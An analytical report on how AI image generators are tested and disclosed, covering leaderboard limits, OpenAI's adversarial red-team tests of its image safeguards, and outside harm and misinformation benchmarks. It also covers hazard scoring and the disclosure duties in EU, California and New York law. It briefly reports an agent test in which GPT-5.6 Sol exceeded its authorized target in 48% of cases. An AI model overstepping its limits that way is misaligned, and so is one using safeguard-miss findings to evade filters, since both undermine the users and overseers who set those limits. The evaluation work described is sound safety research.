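Voters can't easily check facts. A cell diagram with a wrong label can look as good as a correct one, and most people won't look up the answer before they vote. *A new top banana* (2026), a post on a Duke University site, attributes GPT Image 2's record lead on Arena to planning the layout and checking the spelling before drawing. But a correctly spelled label can still point to the wrong part of the cell.

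Rare failures hardly affect a rating. Suppose two models are equally good, except that one ruins 2% of its pictures and loses the vote each time. Its win rate falls from 50% to 49%, which lowers its rating by 7 points, within the margin of error on most leaderboards. Yet a shop that used the model for 10,000 product pictures would get about 200 ruined ones.

Votes on single edits also don't measure how well a model handles a series of edits. A model that leaves the rest of the picture intact in 95% of edits gets through ten edits without damage only 60% of the time, while a model that does so in 99% of edits gets through ten 90% of the time. If voters compared one edit from each model, only about one comparison in 17 would have damage in just one of the two pictures. Arena's multi-image leaderboard covers edits with several input pictures, not several rounds of editing. Since October 26,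 Arena has also counted image votes from its agent mode, where sessions can be longer, but it doesn't publish a separate score for repeated edits.

Finally, voters may reward an attractive picture over one that follows the instructions. Willison (2025) describes a set of editing tasks that a model either passes or fails. One task was to remove all the brown candies from a glass bowl, and only Qwen-Image-Edit, an open model, succeeded. A voter might well prefer a more attractive picture with one brown candy left in the bowl.

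Current models show a similar split. In late September, Artificial Analysis rated GPT Image 2 above Nano Banana Pro by 71 points, which means voters would prefer its pictures about 60% of the time. On GenOlympiad's difficult prompts, however, Nano Banana Pro met every requirement more than twice as often as GPT Image 2. The prompts and settings differ, so voters' taste isn't the only possible reason for the split. But the GenOlympiad result is more relevant to someone who needs a picture to meet exact requirements.

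## Safety and hazard tests of image generators

Leaderboard voters never see the pictures that a developer's safeguards block, so preference ratings contain no information about safety. Developers measure safety separately, and sometimes publish more about it than about quality. OpenAI gave no quality score when it launched Images 2.5 in September 2026, but its system card from the same day has 90 percentages on how the product handled requests for forbidden pictures. Such a card can be easy to miss, as with Images 2.6, where the launch post has no safety section but OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card.

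### One test, three percentages

OpenAI first uses software to check the written request for an image. A monitor model trained to reason about OpenAI's content rules then checks any pictures the user supplied and the finished picture.

For the April card on Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote adversarial prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules on subjects such as sex and violence. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and the consensus of those judgments decided whether the picture broke the rules. OpenAI then counted how many of the forbidden pictures its safeguards would have caught. It ran this test on the standard mode and on a "thinking" mode, which reasons and uses tools before drawing.

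| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the safeguards | 658 | 406 |
| Missed by the safeguards | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of forbidden pictures | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The standard mode drew something forbidden 22% of the time, the safeguards missed 3.9% of those forbidden pictures, and a user would have seen one 0.87% of the time. A journalist could truthfully report any of these figures as the standard mode's failure rate.

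The thinking model drew far fewer forbidden pictures because OpenAI trained it to turn a harmful request into an acceptable picture. However, the safeguards missed a larger share of the forbidden pictures it did draw, perhaps because the remaining cases were less obvious, so the two modes are almost equal on the third figure. The thinking model's figures are less precise than 6,944 pictures would suggest, because OpenAI reran the same 3,112 prompts to collect enough failures.

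A product that refused every request would get a perfect score on this test, and neither of OpenAI's two cards reports how often the safeguards block harmless requests.

### The paired test for Images 2.5

The September card compares the two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0. These are the shares of adversarial prompts that led to an unsafe picture being shown:

| Policy area | Prompts (estimated) | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare |
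|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 3,100 | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Sexual | 193 | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Hate | 555 | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 467 | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 39 | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 265 | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| Political | 282 | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Abuse | 118 | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 245 | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |
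| Other | 914 | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |

OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but readers can estimate it well from the percentages. In the sexual category, for example, 0.52%, 1.04% and 2.07% match 1, 2 and 4 prompts out of 193. The nine areas don't include bias, which HEIM measured in 2023.

Because every model got the same prompts, OpenAI could compare the results prompt by prompt. It used the exact McNemar test, which ignores prompts on which two models had the same outcome. If the models are equally safe, each is equally likely to have the worse outcome on any remaining prompt.

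The overall rates of 1.64% for Images 2.0 and 1.09% for Sunburst are consistent with 51 and 34 unsafe pictures. If no prompt produced an unsafe picture from both models, the test would cover 85 prompts, split 51 to 34. Two equally safe models would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. OpenAI notes in the card that no difference in unsafe pictures shown was significant at the 5% level, so the drop is only weak evidence of an improvement.

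It also isn't evidence that nothing changed. Reaching the cutoff takes at least six prompts on which one model passes and the other fails, all favoring the same model. By the estimates above, Images 2.0 failed fewer than six prompts in each of six of the nine areas, so even a successor that failed none could not have shown a significant improvement there.

OpenAI describes the results that got worse as minor and not statistically significant, but a test this small could easily miss a doubling of the failure rate. In the wrongdoing category, Flare showed about eight unsafe pictures and Images 2.0 about six.

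The significant differences are all in the card's other two outcomes, harmless pictures and blocked requests. Sunburst produced a harmless picture for 77.0% of the adversarial prompts, up from 75.2%, and the safeguards blocked correspondingly fewer requests. The card's "higher is better" label for blocking is misleading because a model that draws fewer forbidden pictures leaves fewer to block.

Twelve of the 60 comparisons with Images 2.0 are statistically significant. Chance would produce about three if nothing had changed, and OpenAI says it didn't adjust for the number of comparisons.

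### Why the two cards can't be combined

In April, Images 2.0 let through 27 forbidden pictures out of 3,112, or 0.87%. In September, OpenAI tested it together with Sunburst and reported 1.64% for Images 2.0 and 1.09% for Sunburst. Comparing Sunburst's result with the April figure instead would suggest that OpenAI's image generator had become less safe.

The gap between 0.87% and 1.64% is probably not due to chance. If the September test also had about 3,100 prompts, the two rates correspond to 27 and 51 unsafe pictures, a difference of 2.7 standard errors. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader, the rules or the safeguards, but it doesn't explain which in the September card. The prompt sets seem to be about the same size, so OpenAI may have reused the prompts and changed something else.

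The comparison within the September card is therefore the better evidence of a trend over time. OpenAI says the findings apply only to that fixed set of prompts and to the models and safeguards it tested, and warns that the automated labels may contain errors.

### Tests for hazardous capability

Hazard tests measure whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by producing a clear diagram of a dangerous procedure, whereas content rules mostly cover pictures that are harmful to look at. OpenAI tracks three such risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Its system card for GPT-5 defines the "High" level in biology as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

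For Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts that might produce a harmful infographic and had a bioweapons expert examine the results. In "limited cases", the expert judged a picture accurate enough that it could help a novice. OpenAI doesn't report how many pictures the expert saw or how many the expert judged this accurate. It decided to apply the safeguards for models rated High in biology.

OpenAI changed the method for Images 2.5. It took existing tests of language models, had the image model draw a picture containing its reasoning and a final answer, and graded only the answer. OpenAI concluded that neither model reached High in biology or cybersecurity, but kept the stricter biology safeguards as a precaution. In April it had ruled out a meaningful cyber risk without testing, reasoning that image models can't create and run code.

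The newer method lets evaluators compare an image model with language models on the same questions. But the score could understate the image model's knowledge, because a wrong answer may mean only that the model garbled the text. The method also misses some of the risk specific to pictures, since a model could fail a written question and still draw a useful diagram. The expert review came closer to measuring that risk, though it relied on one person's judgment.

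The September card also doesn't specify whether the image model could get help from a language model in the hazard tests. On GenOlympiad, Sunburst's score more than doubled when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts.

Google didn't report a separate hazard test for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. Google DeepMind inferred the image model's risk from tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the company's assessments suggested that the two would perform similarly. The image model is a version of Gemini 3 Flash, and its model card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for more on content safety, so the full safety evidence is spread across the three models' cards.

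The inference is reasonable for knowledge, since an image generator is unlikely to contain more biological knowledge than the company's most capable general model. But a picture can make the same information more useful, which weakens the inference. In *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), five people rated 100 harmful pictures and text versions of the same material. On average, they thought the pictures would serve the harmful purpose better. However, the difference was largest for forged evidence and fake computer interfaces, so it may matter less for biological instructions.

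OpenAI also treated image generation as an extension of a language model. It covered the risks added by its 4o image generator in an addendum to the GPT-4o system card (OpenAI, 2025).

### Whether to publish hazard scores

Both OpenAI cards give conclusions about hazards without scores, and neither explains why. In April, OpenAI used 772 images to test the monitor that blocks biological content. It reported that the monitor's recall (the share of harmful images caught) and precision (the share of flagged images that were harmful) were comparable to those of its text monitors, but gave neither figure. The September card repeats the conclusion and also omits the number of images.

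There are good reasons to keep some of this material private. A picture that an expert considers useful to a novice should not be published. Test questions can reveal which steps of a dangerous process are hard, and they lose their value once they enter training data. A malicious user could also use scores to find the most capable model, though this matters less if the developer blocks the relevant requests.

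These reasons apply mostly to questions and pictures, and much less to totals. A statement such as "The model answered 30 of 100 questions correctly, and our cutoff is 60" would help an attacker very little, but would show readers how close the model is to the cutoff and whether the next version is closer. Without such a statement, readers have to trust both OpenAI's measurement and its choice of cutoff. OpenAI also published how many forbidden pictures its safeguards missed, which is arguably more useful to an attacker than a test total.

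The missing scores matter more in cybersecurity than in biology. OpenAI applies the High safeguards in biology whatever the score, so a test error would have limited consequences. In cybersecurity, it treats the model as below the threshold based on the unpublished result.

Zhu and colleagues plan to publish their benchmark's code, scoring rules, total scores and edited examples, but to give the sensitive prompts and pictures only to researchers whose applications they approve. A developer could do much the same, using STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, as a starting point.

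### What outside testers find

Zhu and colleagues built FVH-Bench to study pictures that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as forged records, fake login pages and posters with dangerous medical advice. AI agents wrote 750 candidate requests, and the researchers kept 669, each approved by at least four of five human reviewers. They gave these requests to 11 image generators. Three models from different companies scored each picture from 1 to 5 on how fully it achieved the harmful purpose.

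| Model | Requests refused | Average harm score | Pictures scoring above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.38% | 4.93 | 94.6% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 2.99% | 4.59 | 62.5% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.54% | 4.84 | 85.6% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1.94% | 4.56 | 58.6% |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.05% | 4.76 | 78.6% |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.45% | 3.68 | 16.6% |

The 11 image generators tested refused an average of 2.45% of requests. GPT Image 2 refused the most requests and also made the most harmful pictures. On 300 pictures, the automatic scores had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 with human judges' ratings, so the scores are probably a fair guide to apparent harm. Nobody tested whether the pictures would deceive or injure anyone.

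GPT Image 2 is the model behind Images 2.0, which showed an unsafe picture for at most 1.64% of OpenAI's adversarial prompts. The FVH-Bench results seem to conflict with that figure, most likely because the two tests define harm differently. OpenAI's grader checked for violations of OpenAI's rules, while many of the FVH-Bench pictures contain nothing shocking.

Unsafe-image detectors often miss this kind of harm. Zhu and colleagues tested five existing detectors on 500 pictures that people had confirmed were harmful, and the detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of them. A method that checked separately for each harmful use caught 90.8%, with no false alarms on 200 harmless pictures. OpenAI's grader may be much better than the five detectors, but a low rate of unsafe pictures always depends on which harms the grader is designed to detect.

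The harm scores partly measure skill. Across the 11 models, they had a rank correlation of 0.96 with how well the pictures matched the prompts. Wan 2.7 Image had the lowest harm score but refused almost nothing, so its score is probably low mainly because it is worse at producing what the prompts describe.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested image generators on realistic deception in *False Claims, Credible Images*. They collected 1,000 false claims about real people, places and organizations, and five people checked the claims. They then requested images of each claim in ten formats, such as a newspaper page, a textbook page or a phone alert. They counted how often the image faithfully presented the claim, and separately tested whether the model identified the claim as false when asked.

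| Model | Claims recognized as false | Requests that produced the false picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 100% | 77.0% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 100% | 55.8% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | 45.9% | 73.2% |
| Grok Imagine 2.0 | 58.4% | 89.4% |

A model could score 100% in the first column by calling every claim false, but Ye and colleagues found that all four models also recognized most true statements as true. OpenAI's and Google's models could therefore distinguish false claims from true ones, yet they often drew the requested pictures anyway. Some requests failed because the model refused and others because its picture didn't convey the claim, so Nano Banana 2's 55.8% doesn't mean that it declined the other 44.2%.

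Nano Banana 2 did better than GPT-Image-2 here but refused fewer requests on FVH-Bench, so calling either model "safer" is unclear without specifying the harm.

An earlier and much smaller test gave a higher figure for another Google model. In *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) tested Nano Banana Pro for NewsGuard, which tracks false claims online. They used 30 false claims, five from each of six subjects, including health and US politics. The model made a convincing picture for all 30 on the first attempt, and in three cases it added believable details that the testers hadn't requested. A model with a true rate of 90% would succeed on all 30 about one time in 25, so the result shows a very high rate but not necessarily 100%. The testers also chose only claims that suited pictures.

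Whether a generator should refuse such requests is a separate question. A fake newspaper page could be a film prop or teaching material, and a developer that allows it isn't breaking its own rules. Google's general policy does forbid misleading claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices when they are meant to deceive, but a short prompt rarely reveals the intent.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro…* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide in two image generators, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5. Both did relatively well on regulated kinds of harmful image and worse on adversarial or ambiguous prompts.

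Image generators have also caused harm outside tests. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a review of current image generators, cites Canada's privacy commissioner, who found that people had used Grok to make sexualized deepfakes without consent. It also reports that Google withdrew an image-generation tool from Google Earth after misleading reconstructions spread.

The test results don't show how often this happens, because the testers wrote or selected the requests. OpenAI and Zhu and colleagues both warn that their prompts don't represent ordinary use. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, so even a small share could be many pictures. If one in 10,000 came from a request like those in the September test, and Sunburst's 1.09% failure rate applied, users would see about 4,400 unsafe pictures a week. OpenAI monitors its traffic and could estimate the actual share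 of such requests, but neither card includes an estimate.

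## Why image generators publish fewer capability numbers

OpenAI published detailed safety figures for ChatGPT Images 2.5 but no score for how good the pictures are. It gave no reason in its launch post, so any explanation is an inference.

The usual explanations are that image quality is hard to measure, that companies rely on sample pictures to persuade people, that the product has too many components to score, that the information is in another model's documents, and that the company gains more from publishing other scores. A less charitable explanation is that the results were bad. Comparing launches helps to tell these explanations apart.

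### OpenAI's language and image launches

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the date of Franzen's report, and Images 2.5 five days later. It made similar claims for both but supported them differently:

| Claim | GPT-6 Astra | Images 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| State of the art | Forty rows of scores | Sample pictures and customers' praise |
| Does only what the user asked | Exceeded its authorized target in 0% of cases, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol | "better at editing only what you've asked for" |
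| Faster | About 47% less time per computer task | Up to 50% less waiting |

The second row is the most revealing because it is not obviously easier to measure whether an agent stays within its instructions than whether an image editor does. For Astra, OpenAI built a new test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it oversteps its limits to finish. OpenAI could have built a similar test for image edits.

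The pattern was similar in November. OpenAI opened its Images 2.6 post with speed and weekly use. Thirteen days later, it launched GPT-6.2 with results on at least six tests, according to Newsroom America.

So OpenAI is not generally reluctant to publish scores. The difference must come from image generators themselves or from how OpenAI sells them.

### Is image quality too hard to measure?

Many picture requests have no single right answer, but some do. For example, OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, asks image generators for a wine glass filled to the brim, and anyone can see whether the picture is right. According to OpenRouter's *Media benchmarks*, almost every wine photo in the training data shows a glass about a third full, so the prompt tests whether a model follows the instruction or repeats the usual pattern.

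Spelling can also be checked against a correct answer. IMG.LY's *GenAI Benchmarks*, from a company that sells design software, compares the text in each picture with the text requested in the prompt. When the word was "Aurelia", at least a dozen models got a 100% match, including GPT Image 1.5, Qwen-Image and three versions of Nano Banana, so that test can't rank them. The comparison also ignores capitalization. The software read one of Nano Banana 2's pictures as "AUReLIA" and gave it full marks, though that capitalization would probably be unacceptable in a customer's logo.

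Tests of generated images age quickly and are also new. Baack and colleagues classed ten of the benchmarks in 2025 launches as tests of producing pictures, sound or video. Seven of the ten came out that year, compared with 8 of the 51 mathematics benchmarks. Image developers therefore have few established benchmarks to reuse from one launch to the next. However, all twelve benchmarks for strategic planning also came out in 2025, and developers cited them within months, so companies are evidently willing to use new tests when they want to make a point about agents.

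### Google and OpenAI on the same kind of product

Google publishes quality numbers for its image generators despite these problems. Google DeepMind's model card for Nano Banana 2 gives ratings with error margins, and its ratings for overall preference and visual quality use GenAI-Bench, a public set of prompts. Google's three image cards also contain more than two dozen ratings for OpenAI's models, so there is a fair amount of published evidence about how good those models are, most of it from sources other than OpenAI.

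Cost is not much of an obstacle either. A rating with a 95% interval of ±16 points takes about 1,800 comparisons. If each comparison takes a minute, ten such ratings would take raters about 300 hours, a small expense for a company whose users make billions of images a week.

OpenAI has almost certainly measured quality internally, and very likely chose not to publish the results. Any company that replaces a widely used model needs to check that the new one isn't noticeably worse. According to its card, Google does this with "regression sets", which are prompts based on popular uses of its earlier models. Google doesn't publish the results.

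Part of the difference between the two companies may come from their document formats. Google's model cards have a section for evaluation results, whereas OpenAI's system cards mainly cover safety, so if an OpenAI image launch post has no table of scores, there may be nowhere else to publish one. This is an inference and only a partial explanation, because OpenAI still decides what goes into its posts. Google's consumer posts also contain nearly as few quality scores as OpenAI's.

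The Rundown AI reported that the two Images 2.5 models took the top two places on outside leaderboards, followed by GPT-Image-2, although the entries were still preliminary. Bad results therefore don't explain the lack of published capability numbers for Images 2.5. Images 2.6 is a less clear case because its Sunburst model later scored 38 points below its predecessor on Arena's leaderboard for editing a single image. OpenAI may have seen a similar drop in its own tests, but there is no evidence that it did.

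### Pictures as their own evidence

People can form an opinion of a picture in seconds, but few can do that with a mathematical proof or a large program. Language model developers need scores partly because most readers can't judge the output, whereas image generator developers can show readers the pictures.

OpenAI relies heavily on examples. Its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026), offered an "Image mode" and a "Classic mode", and heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* sent readers to it for "numerous examples" of what the model could do.

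OpenAI's December 2025 launch of GPT-Image-1.5 included a table of benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, a language model. The table, which listed a score of 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified, was sample text for the image model to draw.

The numbers OpenAI does publish fit this explanation well. It gives figures for how long an image takes to make, how many people use the product, and how often the safeguards fail, none of which a still picture can show. It mostly leaves out numbers for what readers think they can see for themselves.

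Sample pictures are poor evidence of reliability. Suppose a model gets a difficult prompt right only 30% of the time. If an employee generates ten pictures and publishes the best, there is a 97% chance that at least one is right (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Readers couldn't tell from the published picture whether the model succeeds 30% or 90% of the time. But if a buyer needed 500 product pictures from similarly difficult prompts, the first model would get about 350 wrong on the first try, and the second about 50.

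Leaderboards supply some of the missing numbers with little effort from the developer, because voters do the evaluating. OpenAI cited Images 2.0's record Arena lead in April, but its September launch post for Images 2.5 didn't mention a rank. This may be because OpenAI published the post on launch day, and the results were still preliminary afterward. The Rundown AI and others reported the ranking anyway, so OpenAI got much of the benefit without publishing or defending a number.

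All this explains why launch posts contain few scores, but not why Google publishes ratings in its model cards and OpenAI doesn't, since both companies have sample pictures.

### Open-weight and closed image generators

Open-weight developers, whose models anyone can download, seem to report more benchmark scores for image generators than closed developers do, though there is less evidence for this than for the other two comparisons.

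*benchmarking cultures 25* is the public page for the dataset that Baack and colleagues built from 2025 launches. Its list of benchmarks includes GenEval, DPG Bench (which uses long, detailed prompts) and two tests of image editing, GEdit Bench and ImgEdit. It also includes "Chinese Word", which tests the drawing of Chinese characters and comes from the August 2025 paper that introduced Qwen-Image, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

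The list doesn't show which launches cited these five tests. Google's card for Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's post for Images 2.5 contain none of them, so most of the citations probably come from open-weight developers.

Developers of downloadable image models have good reasons to use public benchmarks, though these reasons are also inferred. Many of their users are researchers and programmers who choose between models by comparing tables, and who can rerun a public test on their own computers. The developers also have to persuade people to try their models, whereas OpenAI can offer a new image model to ChatGPT's users on launch day.

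The contrast has limits:

- Alibaba published the weights of Qwen-Image 2.1 but based its claim to beat Nano Banana 2 on internal benchmarks. Open weights don't guarantee open tests.
- Google's image generators are closed, and it publishes more ratings than most.
- Across all kinds of models, the percentages in the study imply that closed releases cited 76 different benchmarks and open-weight releases 173. But there were also 35 closed releases and 94 open-weight ones, so open-weight developers don't clearly cite a wider range of tests for each launch.

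Benchmark scores can be less informative than they look, especially if they come from an aging test such as GenEval. Google's preference ratings are harder to reproduce, but they at least record what people thought of current pictures.

### How many of the 27 launches were image generators?

Of the 139 releases that Baack and colleagues studied, 27 named no benchmark. The published data don't show how many of those were image generators. The dataset's file of releases has fields for each model's name, developer, date, size and openness, but not for whether it produces text, pictures or sound, and the published tables don't break down the 27 by type.

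Someone could count the image generators by filtering the file for releases without a benchmark and opening the 27 launch links. Until then, there is no basis for assuming that most of the 27 were image generators. The dataset counts major variants of a model, such as Pro and Flash, as separate releases when the developer made separate claims about their performance. It also includes base models (versions that haven't had the later stages of training) if an announcement mentioned them. So some of the 27 may be text models whose scores appeared under another name.

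According to the dataset's page, a benchmark counted only if the announcement named it and showed the results in a main table or figure. A post that gave an Arena rank only in a sentence could therefore be among the 27 despite containing a quality number.

The count also wouldn't describe image generators in general, because the researchers chose the 11 developers partly by their standing on Arena's chatbot leaderboard. This left out companies that specialize in images, such as Black Forest Labs, the maker of FLUX.

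The low number of image benchmarks is similarly ambiguous. Only ten benchmarks in the dataset test how well models produce pictures, sound or video, compared with 46 that test how well models understand them. Developers may have released few image generators that year, or they may have released many and said little about them. Some launches did include scores for generated images, since GenEval and the editing tests appear in the dataset.

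### Search, prompt rewriting and filters

Current image generators often chain several components together. A language model may rewrite the prompt, a search engine may look up facts, the image model draws the picture, and a filter may block the result. The Next Web reports that OpenAI called Images 2.0 a "generalist model" and declined to specify how it generates pictures. Outsiders therefore can't tell which part of the system is responsible for a good picture.

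This is a reason to describe the settings, but it hardly justifies publishing no numbers. Google dealt with it in its February card by adding one column to let readers compare Nano Banana 2 with and without thinking and search.

OpenAI's April system card likewise separated the model's failures from those of its safeguards. Harnesses create the same problem for language models, and OpenAI addressed it with footnotes in the GPT-6 Astra post.

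### Documents inherited from language models

Google's model card for Nano Banana 2 leaves out the architecture, training data and rules on acceptable use because, according to Google, the model is a version of Gemini 3 Flash, whose card covers them. For hazard tests, it refers readers to Gemini 3.1 Pro's card.

OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 has a section on training data, which describes the sources only in general terms, such as information publicly available on the internet. The safeguards for Images 2.5 build on those for Images 2.0.

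Inheritance explains these gaps well, but it doesn't explain missing measurements of picture quality, because even a complete card for a language model wouldn't show how well the image version draws. Google included its preference ratings in the card that refers readers elsewhere for almost everything else.

### What companies want to prove

OpenAI's stated goal is to build systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Franzen reports that the company presented GPT-6 Astra as the probable start of that era. High scores in programming, science and computer use support such a claim. Better pictures add little support, although illustration is also paid work.

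Baack and colleagues found that the designers of MMMU and MMLU-Pro, two of the most cited tests of 2025, explicitly wanted to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence. No image-generation test had a comparable role in the 2025 launches, and none was among the 15 most popular benchmarks.

Hazard frameworks also contribute to the shortage of capability numbers for image generators. OpenAI's framework gives its staff a reason to assess an image model for severe risks before release, but it doesn't require a preference rating. This would help explain why the Images 2.5 card reports measurements of safety but not of quality.

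Developers came closest to giving a reason in the interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, where they said that disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the model or a regulation requires them. They were talking about topics like bias and energy use, but the same reasoning would apply to a quality table that customers don't ask for.

Investors may also care more about coding and agents than about pictures, but none of these launches provides direct evidence that this affected what a company published about an image generator.

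Google is the main counterexample to the incentives explanation. It has a hazard framework and competes with OpenAI in language models, yet it still publishes image ratings. Incentives can make a quality table a low priority, but they don't prevent a company from publishing one.

### Ranking the explanations

This ranking is for missing quality scores only:

| Rank | Explanation | What it accounts for | Where it fails | Basis |
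|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sample pictures and leaderboards do the selling | Few scores in launch posts from both OpenAI and Google | Google's ratings in model cards | Inferred |
| 2 | Other scores matter more to the company | OpenAI's many language scores, and its safety figures without quality figures | Google has similar incentives | Inferred |
| 3 | Quality is hard to measure | Few shared benchmarks, and ratings instead of percentages | Google and open-weight developers publish anyway | Inferred |
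| 4 | The results were bad | Possibly some individual gaps | Images 2.5 did well in outside tests | Inferred |
| 5 | The product has too many parts | The need for detailed footnotes | Google scores the settings separately | Inferred |
| 6 | The information is in another model's card | Nothing about picture quality | Google's ratings are in the image model's own card | Stated by Google, for other gaps |

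The first two explanations are nearly equal in strength, and they probably work together. If pictures already persuade customers and the company's larger ambitions depend on other scores, its staff have little reason to argue for publishing a table of quality scores. The sample-picture explanation ranks first because it also accounts for Google's consumer posts and predicts which numbers OpenAI does publish.

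Measurement ranks third among the reasons because it affects what a table contains more than whether one exists. The order would be different for missing hazard scores. In Google's case, inherited documents would come first because Google gives that reason itself.

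## What laws and reporting standards ask developers to publish

The main AI regulations, including the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, don't require developers to publish capability scores for general-purpose models.

The three laws mostly concern safety, and much of what they require goes to authorities instead of the public:

| | What developers must publish | What they must give to authorities |
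|---|---|---|
| Capability results | Nothing | EU: evaluation results, on request |
| Safety results | California and New York: summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk. EU code: a summary, where it helps to assess or reduce a risk | EU code: a full report on each of the most powerful models. California and New York: risks from internal use, and serious incidents |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model, including the test results, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Only the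 summary has to be public, so customers have no right to see the test results.

The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test for severe risks, reduce them, and report serious incidents.

The Commission's code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed in 2025, and Meta refused. For each model with systemic risk, signatories send the AI Office a report that covers the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The public gets at most a summary. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the report must also describe how the developer uses the model internally, but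 that the code doesn't specify which details to include.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release such a model, with its release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company.

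A developer whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card or model card.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The term covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Bias, sexual deepfakes and most forged documents fall outside this definition. OpenAI publishes how often its image generator shows sexual or hateful pictures, which SB 53 does not require.

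The law requires a summary of the results but doesn't define "summary". A developer might argue that something like "the model stayed below our threshold" is enough. OpenAI published about that much detail on hazards for its image generators. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger the public, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

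SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An inflated mathematics score wouldn't violate that rule, though it might violate general laws against deceptive advertising.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists the effective date as January 1, 2027. The amended text, also from the New York State Senate, has the same thresholds as SB 53 and requires almost the same contents in the transparency report.

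New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Unlike California, New York also requires large developers to register, and it can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A New York state office can consider further publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency, which may be the most important difference for test results. The office might require developers to publish the settings and sample sizes of their hazard tests. A rule about picture quality would be much harder to justify under that wording.

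New York was still preparing to enforce the law in November 2026. It opened a registration website on November 10. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names a covered company or product. A week after the website opened, the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state will publish a list of the large developers that register. The list will show which companies consider themselves covered, but not necessarily which of their models are.

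Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A bill introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) in July would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would check whether the developer followed its own safety framework and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk matched the evidence. The bill doesn't cover capability scores either.

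*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. The law's scope could also change, since a state department must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

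### Whether the laws cover image generators

| Rule | Main threshold | Does it cover image generators? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | About 10^23 operations | Yes, if they are large enough |
| EU AI Act and code, systemic risk | 10^25 operations | Probably only those built on a large general model |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the risk summaries | Possibly those built on a very large general model |

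The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The test is indicative, so a model that meets it can still fall outside the rules if it does only one narrow task.

The two state laws don't mention image generators. They cover a model only if its developer trained it on broad data, designed it for "generality of output", and made it adaptable to many different tasks. A model that outputs only pictures may not meet the generality condition. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image outputs both text and pictures, so it is more likely to meet it.

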